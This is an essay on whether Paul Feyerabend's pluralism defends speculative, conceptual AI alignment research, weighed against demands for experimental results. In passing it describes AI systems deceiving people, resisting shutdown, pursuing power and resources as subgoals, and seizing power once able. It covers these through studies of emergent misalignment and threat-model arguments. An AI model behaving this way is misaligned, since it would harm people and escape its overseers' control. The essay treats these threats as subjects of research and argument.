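# Does Feyerabend's pluralism justify speculative AI alignment research?

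## Speculative alignment research and the demand for experiments

The alignment problem is how to make sure that AI systems act on the right values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide it into two parts. The normative part is working out which values those should be. The technical part is getting AI systems, above all future systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, to act on whatever values people have chosen. A growing group of AI researchers thinks the problem is hard and that leaving it unsolved could lead to human extinction. The technical part is awkward for anyone used to laboratory science, because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

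Some researchers respond by studying existing systems. Others work with concepts, formal models and arguments about future systems, and run few experiments or none. Whether this speculative work deserves protection from demands for experimental results is a question for the philosophy of science as much as for AI. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who wanted scientists to keep working on weak theories, offers one possible argument for protecting it.

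### Kinds of alignment research

Empirical alignment research relies on experiments with existing machine learning systems. In studies of emergent misalignment, for example, researchers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on one narrow antisocial task, and the model may then also deceive people, resist shutdown and give harmful advice, although nobody trained it to do these things. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), an annual survey of the field, lists 17 outputs on this phenomenon alone.

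Conceptual alignment research works mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. One branch is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, decide and hold goals. A typical problem is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Simple models of decision-making place the agent outside the world, as a chess program is outside the board. The program picks moves, but nothing on the board can alter the program. An AI system's hardware, however, is part of the world the system is trying to predict, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the system, which would include the model, and so on without end. The system's own choice is also a fact about that world. To work out what would happen if it chose differently, it has to reason about a world in which its program gives an output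 that the program does not in fact give. Researchers lack a good account of what correct reasoning would be in these cases, and it isn't obvious which experiment would supply one.

Another kind of conceptual work is the threat-model argument, which claims that advanced AI would cause a particular kind of catastrophe by a stated route. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) gives an example. Developers want systems that can steer events over a long period towards a specific result, such as a cure for cancer, and a system that does this reliably will behave as though it cares about outcomes. But Soares expects training to instil odd correlates of the training signal instead of the goal the developers intended. His analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who like ice cream frozen but dislike it melted.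 A powerful enough system would then pursue outcomes that contain nothing humans value.

The last step of the argument concerns the limits of testing. Suppose a country makes Bob mock dictator of his town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still have beaten him up and he never had an army, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with real power. Soares thinks that laboratory tests of AI have the same limitation, and that someone will eventually have to trust a theory the first time failure is fatal.

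Conceptual and empirical research are not always easy to separate. Arb Research classifies some attempts to formalise explanations of what neural networks do as "theory", and *Learning Theory*, a page from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers how training shapes a system's behaviour in settings it wasn't trained on. This work is mathematics about systems that people can run, so researchers can readily combine it with experiments. Agent foundations and threat-model arguments are more vulnerable to the demand for experiments.

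### The weak demand and the strong demand

The weak form of the demand for experiments is that conceptual work should eventually connect to experiments, while the strong form is that work without machine learning results deserves no funding or credence. Someone who makes only the weak demand could still fund ten years of theorem-proving.

Some people in agent foundations accept the weak demand as ordinary good practice. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* recommends ordering checks by the effort they require. Thought experiments come first because they take almost none and rule out a surprising number of bad ideas. Next, the theorist builds a small simulation, which forces the framework to make predictions when it might otherwise only redescribe things after the fact. Building something in the real world comes last. The essay also recommends choosing a falsification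 criterion before spreading an idea.

Others resist even this much. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, and says that any he could devise would amount to filling in a bureaucratic form. He cannot experiment on powerful agents because there are none, and he thinks building one to study would be far too dangerous. He also thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Nor does he think he is short of data. He argues that chemists observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas people studying AI already know the laws (the mathematics of computation, the learning algorithms) and need to work out what phenomena will follow. He is happy for other alignment researchers to experiment on current models, since they are asking different questions. Fernand0 dismisses the call for empirical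 grounding as "a meaningless valley of compromise" in the title of a post in the series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*.

A long reply to Altair's post, from a commenter who does not work on AI safety, comes close to making the strong demand. The commenter argues that experiments are how anyone finds out whether a piece of mathematics describes something real, and that researchers can experiment on humans, who are at least sometimes agents, and on language models, which are easy to query repeatedly. The commenter asks why anybody would trust a theory of agency about a superintelligence if it explains nothing about either. The commenter also claims that approaches without such feedback "almost universally fail", and asks why anyone should fund agent foundations if it turns out to be a pretty branch of mathematics with no practical use.

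That "if" leaves room for a theory that has implications for humans or current models, even when its inventor has published no machine learning results, so the reply is slightly weaker than the strong demand. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about arguments for AI catastrophe, and one reader objected that they would let only empirical evidence count. The strong demand also combines two penalties, no money and no belief, and it is not clear that they have to go together.

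### "Pre-paradigmatic"

A field is pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, when its researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. People apply the word to alignment because, as Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* explains, researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but are still looking for definitions with which to state them.

If alignment researchers share no methods, critics who demand experiments cannot point to an agreed test that conceptual work has failed. *Disagreements about alignment* similarly argues that because alignment does not follow the standard scientific method, its researchers may not agree on which agendas could work at all. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* concludes from the comments under a post by Altair that even the nature of agent foundations is not well settled.

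The word is a weak defense of speculative research, though. *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* observes that most people who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn, and that it is hard to know what they mean by it. It also suggests that the field is young and only needs time to arrive at a paradigm, which nothing guarantees.

### Who does conceptual work in 2026

Fewer people do speculative alignment research than the volume of argument about it might suggest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety in 2025. It lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the best-known home of agent foundations, as having 10 FTEs and closing in 2024, though MIRI still exists. MIRI turned to advocacy, and comments under its June 2024 newsletter discuss the agent foundations team's split from it. Dovetail,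 Altair's research group, averaged about 2 FTEs over 2024, by his count in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*.

For comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Teams inside AI companies do most of this work. The two counts clearly use different definitions of the field, since otherwise almost everyone in it would work on iterative alignment. Theory also makes up a small share of outputs. Arb's theory agendas, including those on corrigibility and on how concepts form, list 65 outputs for 2025 in a review of some 800 links, or about 8 percent. Agent foundations proper has 10 outputs, while sparse coding, a single family of techniques for reading the internals of neural networks, has 44.

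These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found invented titles in one section. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture work on problems that already lend themselves to papers, so they probably undercount conceptual work. Still, only a very large undercount would change the overall conclusion.

There is no good headcount for 2026, only names and plans. Individuals continue to publish. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, proposes treating agency as a modelling strategy, so that calling something an agent is a way of compressing and predicting its behaviour. The main development is Sequent, a nonprofit whose launch Clark (2026) reported in June in *Import AI 461*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded it together with Timaeus, an alignment theory group. They want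 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hope to raise an initial $100–150 million. Even 40 staff would be four times the size of MIRI's old group.

Sequent's founders think the AI companies' empirical programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before a superintelligence is trained, that things will go well. They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they don't, which is more or less Soares's worry about Bob. But they plan to combine theory with "associated empirics", so Sequent would probably satisfy the weak demand easily and is a poor example of a theory group that refuses to do experiments. A fair guess for the number of people working on pure agent foundations in 2026 is a few dozen.

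### Where Feyerabend comes in

Feyerabend (1924–1994) studied physics before philosophy and is best known for the book *Against Method*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he argued early on for theoretical pluralism and for more tolerance of new proposals, such as David Bohm's "hidden variables" account of quantum theory. At the time he belonged to the school of Karl Popper, for whom a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. He broke with it in December 1967, having concluded that Popper's rule, like every other rule of method, had limits. Under this view, his methodological anarchism, any rule may at times rightly be broken. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, quoted in the blog post *Anything goes*, explains that Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" describes how the real history of science looks to someone who believed in a single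 method. It does not mean that scientists can use any methods they like, or none.

Alignment researchers seldom cite Feyerabend, and a web search turns up few explicit uses of his work. In the clearest example, *No one size fit all epistemic strategy*, Shimi (2022), writing at the alignment company Conjecture, credits Feyerabend with accurate criticisms of existing methodologies but faults him, along with Popper and Kuhn, for wanting a few simple rules that apply everywhere. This complaint is slightly odd, since Feyerabend thought that every rule had exceptions. Shimi would rather ask which research strategy suits which field.

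Shimi argues for pluralism elsewhere, without drawing on Feyerabend. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* uses the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of chemistry, in which nineteenth-century chemists kept several imperfect accounts of electrolysis in use and later combined parts of them. Chang provides an indirect link to Feyerabend, because Chang (2024), *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, discusses Feyerabend's pluralism as the rival of Kuhn's view that a normal science has one paradigm. The contrast is a little awkward for people who defend their work as pre-paradigmatic, because Kuhn saw such variety as a stage that a science outgrows, while Feyerabend wanted it to last.

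The Feyerabendian defence of speculative alignment work is therefore largely a reconstruction. Researchers do argue that the field has no agreed method, that the systems in question do not exist yet, and that pursuing several approaches in parallel is better than pursuing one. Feyerabend's general theory of science would tie these arguments together.

People take three positions on whether the defence succeeds. Defenders of conceptual work say that a young theory needs time and rivals before it can be tested fairly, and that demanding machine learning results now would kill good ideas along with bad ones. Critics of this work say that pluralism has become an excuse for a community to hold on to claims that no observation could count against and to ignore anyone who points this out. A third group says that researchers should be free to pursue such ideas, and perhaps receive some funding, provided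 that they expose the ideas to serious criticism and do not ask anyone to believe or act on them as established.

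## Feyerabend's argument for keeping weak theories alive

Feyerabend's best argument for protecting weak theories starts from a wish that most empiricists share, to test accepted theories as hard as possible. He argues that hard testing requires rivals to those theories, including rivals that the evidence currently counts against. This argument is more conventional than the view that scientists may do as they please, and more useful for defending a research programme, since that view would also permit a funder to close the programme down.

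Feyerabend did not number his premises. Most of them appear in Feyerabend's *Consolations for the Specialist*, a 1970 essay on Thomas Kuhn, and the rest in the third edition of *Against Method* (1993). Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory meets the evidence only with the help of other theories, for example theories of instruments, of perception or of how moving objects behave.
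2. Those other theories may be mistaken or out of date, so a clash with the evidence does not show that the theory under test is at fault.
3. Some facts that would refute an accepted theory come to light, or count as refutations, only when somebody uses a rival theory that contradicts it.
4. A rival can do this only once people have developed it, and they usually have to start before the evidence favours it.
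5. So anyone who wants to test accepted theories severely should let people invent rivals, and let them go on improving those rivals despite evidence against them.

Feyerabend's conclusion, pluralism, combines two pieces of advice. Proliferation means inventing and developing theories that conflict with the accepted theory, even when it is well supported. Tenacity means keeping and improving a promising theory despite known evidence against it.

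### Auxiliary sciences

Feyerabend uses the term "auxiliary sciences" for the other theories people need to derive a testable prediction from a theory. Some of them serve as extra premises. For example, to predict where a dropped stone will land if the earth moves, as Copernicus claimed, an astronomer also needs a theory of how motion affects falling objects. Aristotelian physics implied that a stone dropped from a tower on a moving earth would land well away from the tower's foot. The stone landed at the foot, so Aristotelian physicists concluded that the earth stood still. Their observation was correct, but their theory of motion was wrong, and the observation counted against Copernicus until Galileo replaced that theory.

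Other auxiliary sciences determine what counts as an observation. The first telescopic images of the sky were indistinct and partly contradictory. According to Feyerabend, only one theory of the time could have helped astronomers tell real features of the sky from illusions created by the telescope, and simple tests had already refuted it. He suggests that nobody would have expected the right physiology of vision to appear as soon as Copernicanism and the telescope were invented.

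Feyerabend says that basic theories and auxiliary subjects are often "out of phase". A new theory may run into contrary evidence merely because it does not yet fit the rest of science. He therefore thinks scientists may keep the theory even if they cannot immediately offer a testable explanation of the clash. A stricter philosopher would ask the theory's supporters to say at once which auxiliary science is wrong and how they would fix it.

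Feyerabend supports this allowance with examples from history. Physicists kept the special theory of relativity although Walter Kaufmann's measurements of 1906 clearly contradicted it, and Niels Bohr introduced his model of the atom despite precise contrary evidence. Feyerabend holds that no interesting theory has ever agreed with all the known facts in its field, so a strict rule of dropping whatever conflicts with the facts would leave science with nothing. That seems right as far as it goes, but most of his examples are theories that succeeded. To learn how often tenacity works, one would also want to count the wrong theories that people clung to for decades, and he does not attempt this.

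### Why an old theory has an unfair advantage

Contaminated evidence gives scientists a reason not to drop a theory too quickly, but they need a different reason to invent a new one when the old one is doing well. Feyerabend argues for one by attacking what he calls the consistency condition, the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories.

An accepted theory fits a finite set of observations to within some margin of error. If a rival disagrees with it only beyond the range or precision of those observations, the rival fits them equally well. For example, Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, while Newton's theory makes it decrease slightly with distance from the centre of the earth. Near the ground the difference is imperceptible, so the same measurements support both. A scientist who rejects the rival because it contradicts the accepted theory is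 favouring the accepted theory for having come first. The same rule would have protected the rival if the order had been reversed.

Feyerabend admits that this does not show that anyone should work on the rival, and he states the opposing case well. The objection is that adopting a new theory with no more evidence behind it than the old one means learning a new formalism and rewriting the textbooks for no gain. Scientists should instead spend the time collecting facts, which will show where the accepted theory goes wrong, if it does.

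He replies that this is sound advice only if the facts that would expose the theory's faults are available whether or not anybody considers alternatives to it. He calls this assumption the autonomy principle. If it is true, scientists don't need rival theories to find those faults. His main evidence against it comes from the physics of heat.

### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid or gas, visible through a microscope. It threatened the phenomenological theory of heat, which relates heat, temperature and work without assuming anything about what heat is. The second law of that theory rules out a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, a device that keeps drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns all of it into work. A Brownian particle behaves like such a machine, because it keeps moving against the resistance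 of the liquid and gets the energy for this from the liquid's heat. Brownian motion therefore refutes the second law as the phenomenological theory stated it (physicists now treat the law as statistical).

Feyerabend says we do not know whether physicists with only the phenomenological theory and a microscope would have noticed that the particle had any bearing on the second law. He guesses that they would have treated it as an oddity. He says flatly that they could not have shown that it refutes the law. To do that, they would have needed the particle's exact path, so that they could work out the change in its kinetic energy and the energy it spent on overcoming resistance. They would also have needed to measure temperature and heat transfer in the liquid precisely enough to show that the heat lost there matched the energy gained by the particle. According to Feyerabend, the laws of nature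 prevent any experiment from measuring the path or the heat that finely, so better instruments would not help.

The refutation came instead through a rival, the kinetic theory, on which heat is the random motion of molecules. Einstein used it to calculate the statistics of the particles' movement. In its usual form his result is:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, where D = kT / 6πηr

Here ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance that particles move along one direction in a time t, T is the absolute temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid, r is the radius of a particle and k is Boltzmann's constant. Experimenters could now test this equation without following a particle's exact path or accounting for the heat. They could record where many particles were at the beginning and end of a fixed interval and average the squared distances. Feyerabend points out that The Svedberg and Jean Perrin carried out the crucial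 experiments only after Einstein's calculation.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that scientists could have found the facts without the rival theory. Trubody (2025, *Find Men*) quotes him dismissing Feyerabend's whole position as "a series of non-sequiturs".

Laudan has a good case on relevance. A physicist who believed only in the phenomenological theory could have seen that the particles never come to rest and asked where they were getting the energy. Feyerabend more or less concedes this when he writes "we do not know", and he is only guessing that physicists would have shrugged it off.

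The objection does less damage to the claim about refutation. Even if physicists sometimes doubt a law without a full account of the energy, and a jitter that never stops might have been enough, something has to single out that oddity from the many that, on Feyerabend's view, every theory leaves unexplained. He notes that Kuhn, his opponent in the 1970 essay, agrees with him that alternatives magnify anomalies scientists would otherwise put up with. Experimenters also learned from the kinetic theory which quantity to measure, and it is hard to see how they could have learned this from the phenomenological theory.

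So the premise holds in a modest form: a rival theory can sometimes turn an oddity into a refutation, and it can suggest a test that nobody would otherwise have thought of. This is enough to refute the autonomy principle as a universal rule, but it does not show that refutations usually need a rival. Feyerabend says the example seems to him "typical", though it is the only one he works through in detail.

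The Brownian case also depended on the kinetic theory being mathematical enough for Einstein to derive a measurable quantity from it. Feyerabend describes the rivals that expose decisive facts as "factually adequate", meaning they fit the known facts about as well as the theory they challenge. The case therefore supports giving a young theory time to reach that stage, but not the idea that a theory which never reaches it is testing anything. Feyerabend sets no deadline for reaching it, though he teased his friend Imre Lakatos for the same omission.

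### Holding on, and letting go

In the 1970 essay, Feyerabend defines tenacity as the advice to pick, from a number of theories, the one that promises the most fruitful results, and to stick to it even if it runs into considerable difficulties. He would keep the theory even if it became inconsistent with the data, and he contrasts this with a milder rule from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who would drop it at that point.

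Feyerabend gives several reasons for keeping weak theories alive. Theories can improve, and may come to explain the difficulties that defeated their original versions. Experiments are also unreliable, and different experimenters make different mistakes. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt to detect the earth's motion through the ether, he found disturbances that took about twenty-five years to explain. The physicist H. A. Lorentz had given up in despair long before then. Feyerabend also adopts Kuhn's argument that a theory supplies the standards by which its users tell success from failure, so dropping it too early leaves them with nothing to argue from. He considers the uneven development of the auxiliary sciences the most important reason.

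Tenacity raises the problem of what could remove a theory if contrary data are not enough. Feyerabend answers that other theories can. If a rival makes the old theory's difficulties more acute and also promises a way to solve them, the old theory is no longer the most promising one available, and the advice to stick with the most promising theory becomes advice to leave it. This is why he claims, in a footnote about Putnam, that holding a theory against the data creates problems that scientists can solve only by using several mutually inconsistent theories at once.

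That footnote deserves more attention than it gets, because it implies that tenacity is not safe on its own. A community that keeps its theory whatever the data show, and has no serious rival to compare it with, has given up both ways of discovering a mistake. Proliferation without tenacity is not much better, since scientists would abandon the rival theories before developing them enough to challenge the established one.

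Feyerabend thinks that real science combines the two, and his example is nineteenth-century physics. The mechanical worldview, the phenomenological theory of heat, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell were incompatible, yet scientists held all three at the same time. He argues that the interaction between them brought down classical physics. He grants that most scientists may have taken no part in this and gone on solving small puzzles. He credits the progress both to a "proliferating minority" and to the experimenters who paid attention to that minority's problems and strange predictions.

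### How weak may a theory be?

The 1970 definition is fairly selective, because it applies only to the theory that *promises* the most. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend is much less selective. He recommends trying to improve the theories that appear to lose the competition, and he is willing to take alternatives from ancient myths and "the fantasies of cranks". He even suggests elaborating the Genesis account of creation and using it to measure the success of the theory of evolution.

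The philosopher Mary Hesse asked why, in that case, nobody goes back to Aristotle or to Voodoo for an objective criticism of modern science. Feyerabend replied that people have often done something similar. The old Pythagorean idea that the earth moves was discarded after Aristotle and Ptolemy, but Copernicus revived it and used it to defeat the theories that had defeated it. Feyerabend also cites traditional Chinese medicine, which the Communist government revived in the 1950s for political reasons. He credits the revival with exposing sizeable gaps in Western medicine. He concludes that outsiders may sometimes have to force proliferation on a science that has become intolerant, and adds only in brackets that success cannot be guaranteed, "see the Lysenko affair". That example deserves more discussion, because the Soviet state imposed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories of heredity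 on its biologists, with terrible results.

Feyerabend's reply to Hesse shows that nobody can rule an idea out for good merely because it is old or ridiculous. But Hesse's question can also be read as one about priorities, and Feyerabend has no real answer to that. There are far more discarded ideas than people to work on them, and we can infer very little about the rest from the one that became Copernicanism. (People have since tried to use computer models to study whether a field does better on average with more theories.) In *A Pluralism Worth Having*, a dissertation that defends Feyerabend, Shaw (2018) reads Feyerabend's pluralism as an account of which theories to pursue. But Shaw also uses economic and social considerations from the pragmatist philosopher C. S. Peirce to constrain proliferation and tenacity. If even a defender has to take constraints from someone else, Feyerabend probably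 did not supply enough of his own.

Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" does little for someone defending a weak theory, on either of its two main readings. On the literal reading, it is itself a rule of method, and all procedures are equally good. Trubody lists several critics who read it this way, including Michael Devitt, who thought it made the difference between science and non-science meaningless. A rule that protects every theory equally gives nobody a reason to work on a particular one. On the ironic reading, which Kidd gives and Trubody prefers, Feyerabend is reducing to absurdity his opponents' search for a single method. The slogan is then a point about philosophers and doesn't support any particular theory. Feyerabend endorses the ironic reading in his preface, where he calls the slogan "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist" and denies holding it as a principle. He is partly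 to blame for the literal reading, though, because his first chapter presents "anything goes" as the only principle that anyone can defend in all circumstances.

### What the argument asks of the people it protects

Feyerabend lets people pursue any idea, but he requires them to develop it and compare it with its rivals. In the 1970 essay, he says that nobody need suppress an idea, however bizarre. He immediately adds that tenacity means more than following one's inclinations. People must also use criticism to develop them, until the idea is better articulated and its defenders understand what they are defending. This criticism includes comparing the idea with existing alternatives.

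Feyerabend also wanted critics from outside one's own tradition. *The Anachronistic Anarchist*, Lloyd's sympathetic 1996 paper, counts this among his central commitments. Insiders are not the only competent critics, and they have to address outsiders seriously instead of merely tolerating them. Feyerabend's reason is the same one he gave for rivals in general, that people use their basic assumptions all the time and so cannot easily see them. He wrote that "prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis", and people need what he calls an external standard of criticism to get that contrast.

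In *Against Method*, Feyerabend takes from John Stuart Mill a description of what happens to a school of thought without realistic alternatives. A new view begins with a hostile audience and needs excellent arguments to get a hearing. Once it succeeds, its doubtful points turn into slogans, and its debates with opponents become standardised and unrealistic, because the opponents have to put their case in terms that presuppose the view they are disputing. The school can still list its achievements, but so can any school that has been around for a while, and with nothing to compare them to, nobody can say what they are worth. Feyerabend was thinking of quantum mechanics and modern medicine, but the description could also apply to a small school.

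Lloyd points out that Feyerabend also wanted people to treat a new theory as a claim about how the world is and to apply it everywhere they could, instead of using it only to make a few predictions. He thought that only this would produce the strongest possible criticism of the received view. Applying the new theory so widely also puts it at risk, because it can fail in more places.

Feyerabend put the point most sharply in a 1964 paper, "Realism and Instrumentalism". As commentators usually report the passage, he distinguished the crank from the respectable thinker by the research each does after adopting a view, even though the view may be exactly the same. The crank goes on defending it in its original, undeveloped form. The respectable thinker works out the details, learns the difficulties and addresses the cases that seem to favour the other side. The precise wording matters little,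 because Feyerabend asks for the same kind of work in his 1970 essay without mentioning cranks. The distinction also fits his later willingness to borrow from cranks' fantasies, since a good scientist may take an idea from a crank and develop it as the crank did not.

### Do the duties survive the anarchism?

In the last section of the 1970 essay, Feyerabend criticizes the position he took in the earlier sections. He attributes it to "Feyerabend₁", whom he describes as a Popperian, and says that science is and should be more irrational than Feyerabend₁ was prepared to admit. He had read an earlier version of the paper to Karl Popper's seminar in March 1967, nine months before he broke with Popper's school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was at that break that he decided to give up developing a positive, normative model of how to acquire knowledge. So one might suspect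 that the mature Feyerabend had abandoned the duties and kept only the freedom.

Parts of *Against Method* make it unclear whether Feyerabend is in a position to impose duties on anybody. He denies that he wants to replace one set of general rules with another. He also warns readers that his demonstrations express no "deep convictions", and compares the anarchist to an undercover agent who plays the game of reason to undermine reason's authority.

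Commentators disagree about whether Feyerabend's later work is normative. Lloyd reads it as explicitly normative and as a defence of a permissive kind of rationality. Trubody thinks it is a mistake to read Feyerabend's remarks about science as instructions for doing it. *Against Method* partly supports both readings, because its requirement is conditional. A scientist who *wishes to* maximise the empirical content of his views must compare them with other views and try to improve the views that fare worse. The principle of proliferation already had this form in 1970. In *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, Bschir (2024) states explicitly that proliferation becomes imperative if the aim of science is progress through changes of paradigm.

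The duties probably survive in that conditional form. They could not survive as exceptionless rules, since Feyerabend's methodological anarchism leaves no rule without exceptions. Suppose the supporters of some theory claim to be an exception. They want it protected from contrary evidence, but they do not plan to develop it much or compare it with anything. The anarchist has no rule that forbids this. But the supporters cannot use the argument from severe testing, which justifies protecting a theory only if somebody works on it, because a rival helps to test an accepted theory only once it is developed enough to show where the accepted theory goes wrong. They could still appeal to the claim that every rule has exceptions, but they would have to explain why their case is one of them.

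Feyerabend also gave another defence of pluralism, which seems less demanding. He often argued that pluralism is good for people, whatever it does for knowledge, because it lets them develop their talents and follow their inclinations. In the introduction to the Chinese edition of *Against Method*, he called his motive for the book humanitarian, not intellectual. On this view, a person might deserve the freedom to work on an idea even if it never helps to test anything. But Bschir finds that Feyerabend never argued systematically that opposing views are anti-humanitarian, and never explained what he meant by "humanitarianism". The argument also looks like a reason to leave people alone rather than a reason to fund them or agree with them.

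The later Feyerabend offers arguments to both sides of the funding question. He rejects the argument that people who use a "non-scientific" procedure should get no money, because he thinks there is no uniform scientific procedure for them to have violated. But he also compares scientists to architects, whom people can judge only after the building has stood up or fallen down. He concludes that scientists know more details but are no better than anybody else at judging scientific promises in advance. He therefore thinks the public should have a say in research that affects it, and that a democracy should subject research programmes to public control. This position is more demanding than his earlier Popperian one, because a protected research community now also has to face outsiders who have no rival theory and may simply be unconvinced.

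## The case for protecting conceptual alignment work

According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, progress in deep learning has come almost entirely from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and researchers will probably align deep learning systems the same way. If the rest of the field works like this, people who defend conceptual alignment work need to explain why alignment is an exception.

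### A disease that has not appeared yet

Shimi compares alignment research to curing a disease that does not exist yet, with no patients to examine or try drugs on. He thinks alignment researchers are even worse off, because the technology that would cause the problem does not exist either. Scientists normally test their claims against observations, while engineers build the best thing they can, see how it fails and fix it. Neither approach is possible with a system that nobody has built. Researchers can experiment on existing models, but they then need a separate argument that the future system will resemble those models in the ways that matter.

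Shimi thinks experiments are still useful but lose the privileged position they have elsewhere. He thinks researchers should use every way of producing knowledge they can find, as long as they say what each one is and examine it.

One of his examples comes from theoretical computer science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, simple mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle which state gets which reward. In environments with enough symmetry, the best strategy for most of the shuffled versions includes the subgoals Bostrom described.

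Shimi compares this to the simplex algorithm, which takes exponential time on its worst inputs but runs quickly in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by adding a little noise to the inputs and averaging the running times. They found that the worst inputs are so rare and isolated that slightly changing one is enough to make the algorithm run quickly. Goals that don't encourage power-seeking may be rare and isolated in the same way, in which case a developer who aims for one and misses slightly will probably get a goal that does encourage it.

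As Shimi points out, this gives critics something specific to criticize. Neither Bostrom nor Turner showed how developers choose goals in practice. Training might produce exactly the rare harmless goals, or the goals it would realistically produce by narrowly missing might form a much smaller set in which harmless goals are common. Shimi found these weak points without running any experiments, which helps his case. But which goals training produces is partly an empirical question that people can study in existing models. So the example shows that conceptual work can pose a good question, but it is weaker evidence that such work can answer one.

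Experiments would add less to another of his examples, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals. Complexity theorists have proved that certain techniques cannot, by themselves, settle the P versus NP problem, so anyone with a new proof can quickly check whether it relies on them alone. The orthogonality thesis similarly blocks the inference from "a clever AI would understand what we meant" to "it would do what we meant", though it does not predict what a real system will do.

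Even critics accept part of Shimi's argument. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an existing unfriendly superintelligence. They ask instead for a theory that is supported by evidence and makes testable predictions about earlier systems. The disease comparison is a weak reply to that request, because a doctor preparing for a new disease could still show that her theory works on old ones.

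### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They argue that developers can safely test an alignment method only Before, while AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist attempts to change their goals, but that the method has to work After, when systems could do both. This generalises Soares's worry about Bob, the mock dictator whose good behaviour in a small town proves little.

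An obvious response is to fake the later conditions by tricking a weak AI into believing it could seize power, then training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system dumb enough to fall for this has seen only fake weapons, while the system that matters will see real ones. Developers could also try to read an AI's mind and reproduce in the laboratory the state it would enter if it had a real opportunity. But to predict that state, they would need a theory of cognition that covers how minds change as they become superintelligent or build smarter successors, and nobody can test that part of the theory before an AI is able to seize power. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because people would get only one attempt at that too.

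Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that people who call this unscientific talk to the designers of space probes, who also cannot test their work in the environment where it must succeed. These engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but they have strong predictive theories, which AI developers lack. The supplement adds a parable in which aliens promise humanity great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destruction if it fails. Physicists who knew only Newtonian mechanics would fail despite the theory's many successful predictions, because it breaks down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

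Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that AI will improve continuously and give developers many chances to learn. A commenter replies that developers will still have to generalise from failures they can observe to failures that would kill them. A harder point to answer, from another comment, is that an American machine usually works in Australia. A change of conditions therefore matters only if the new conditions differ in a relevant way, and the abstract argument does not show that they do.

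Defenders can say that the relevant difference is motive, since an AI that could win has a reason to fight that it lacked when it was bound to lose. That is a good answer if the AI wants something its developers don't want it to have, but the before-and-after argument does not settle whether training produces such systems. The argument therefore shows that somebody will have to rely on an untested generalisation, but not how likely that generalisation is to fail.

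The argument is also a slightly odd defence of conceptual research. Newtonian mechanics fails in the parable despite being a superb theory, so an elegant theory of agency would not guarantee safety either. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should push the frontier of AI at all. Someone could accept every step of the argument and fund a campaign for a ban instead of conceptual research, which is roughly what MIRI chose to do.

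### Looking where the light is

Even if alignment needs theory, that theory needs special protection only if researchers would otherwise produce too little of it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, his postmortem of December 2024, John Wentworth argues that they would. He begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers similarly work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

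He explains this mainly by selection. Suppose one newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another newcomer works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He soon has some toy results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, while it is very hard to measure how much he has improved humanity's chances.

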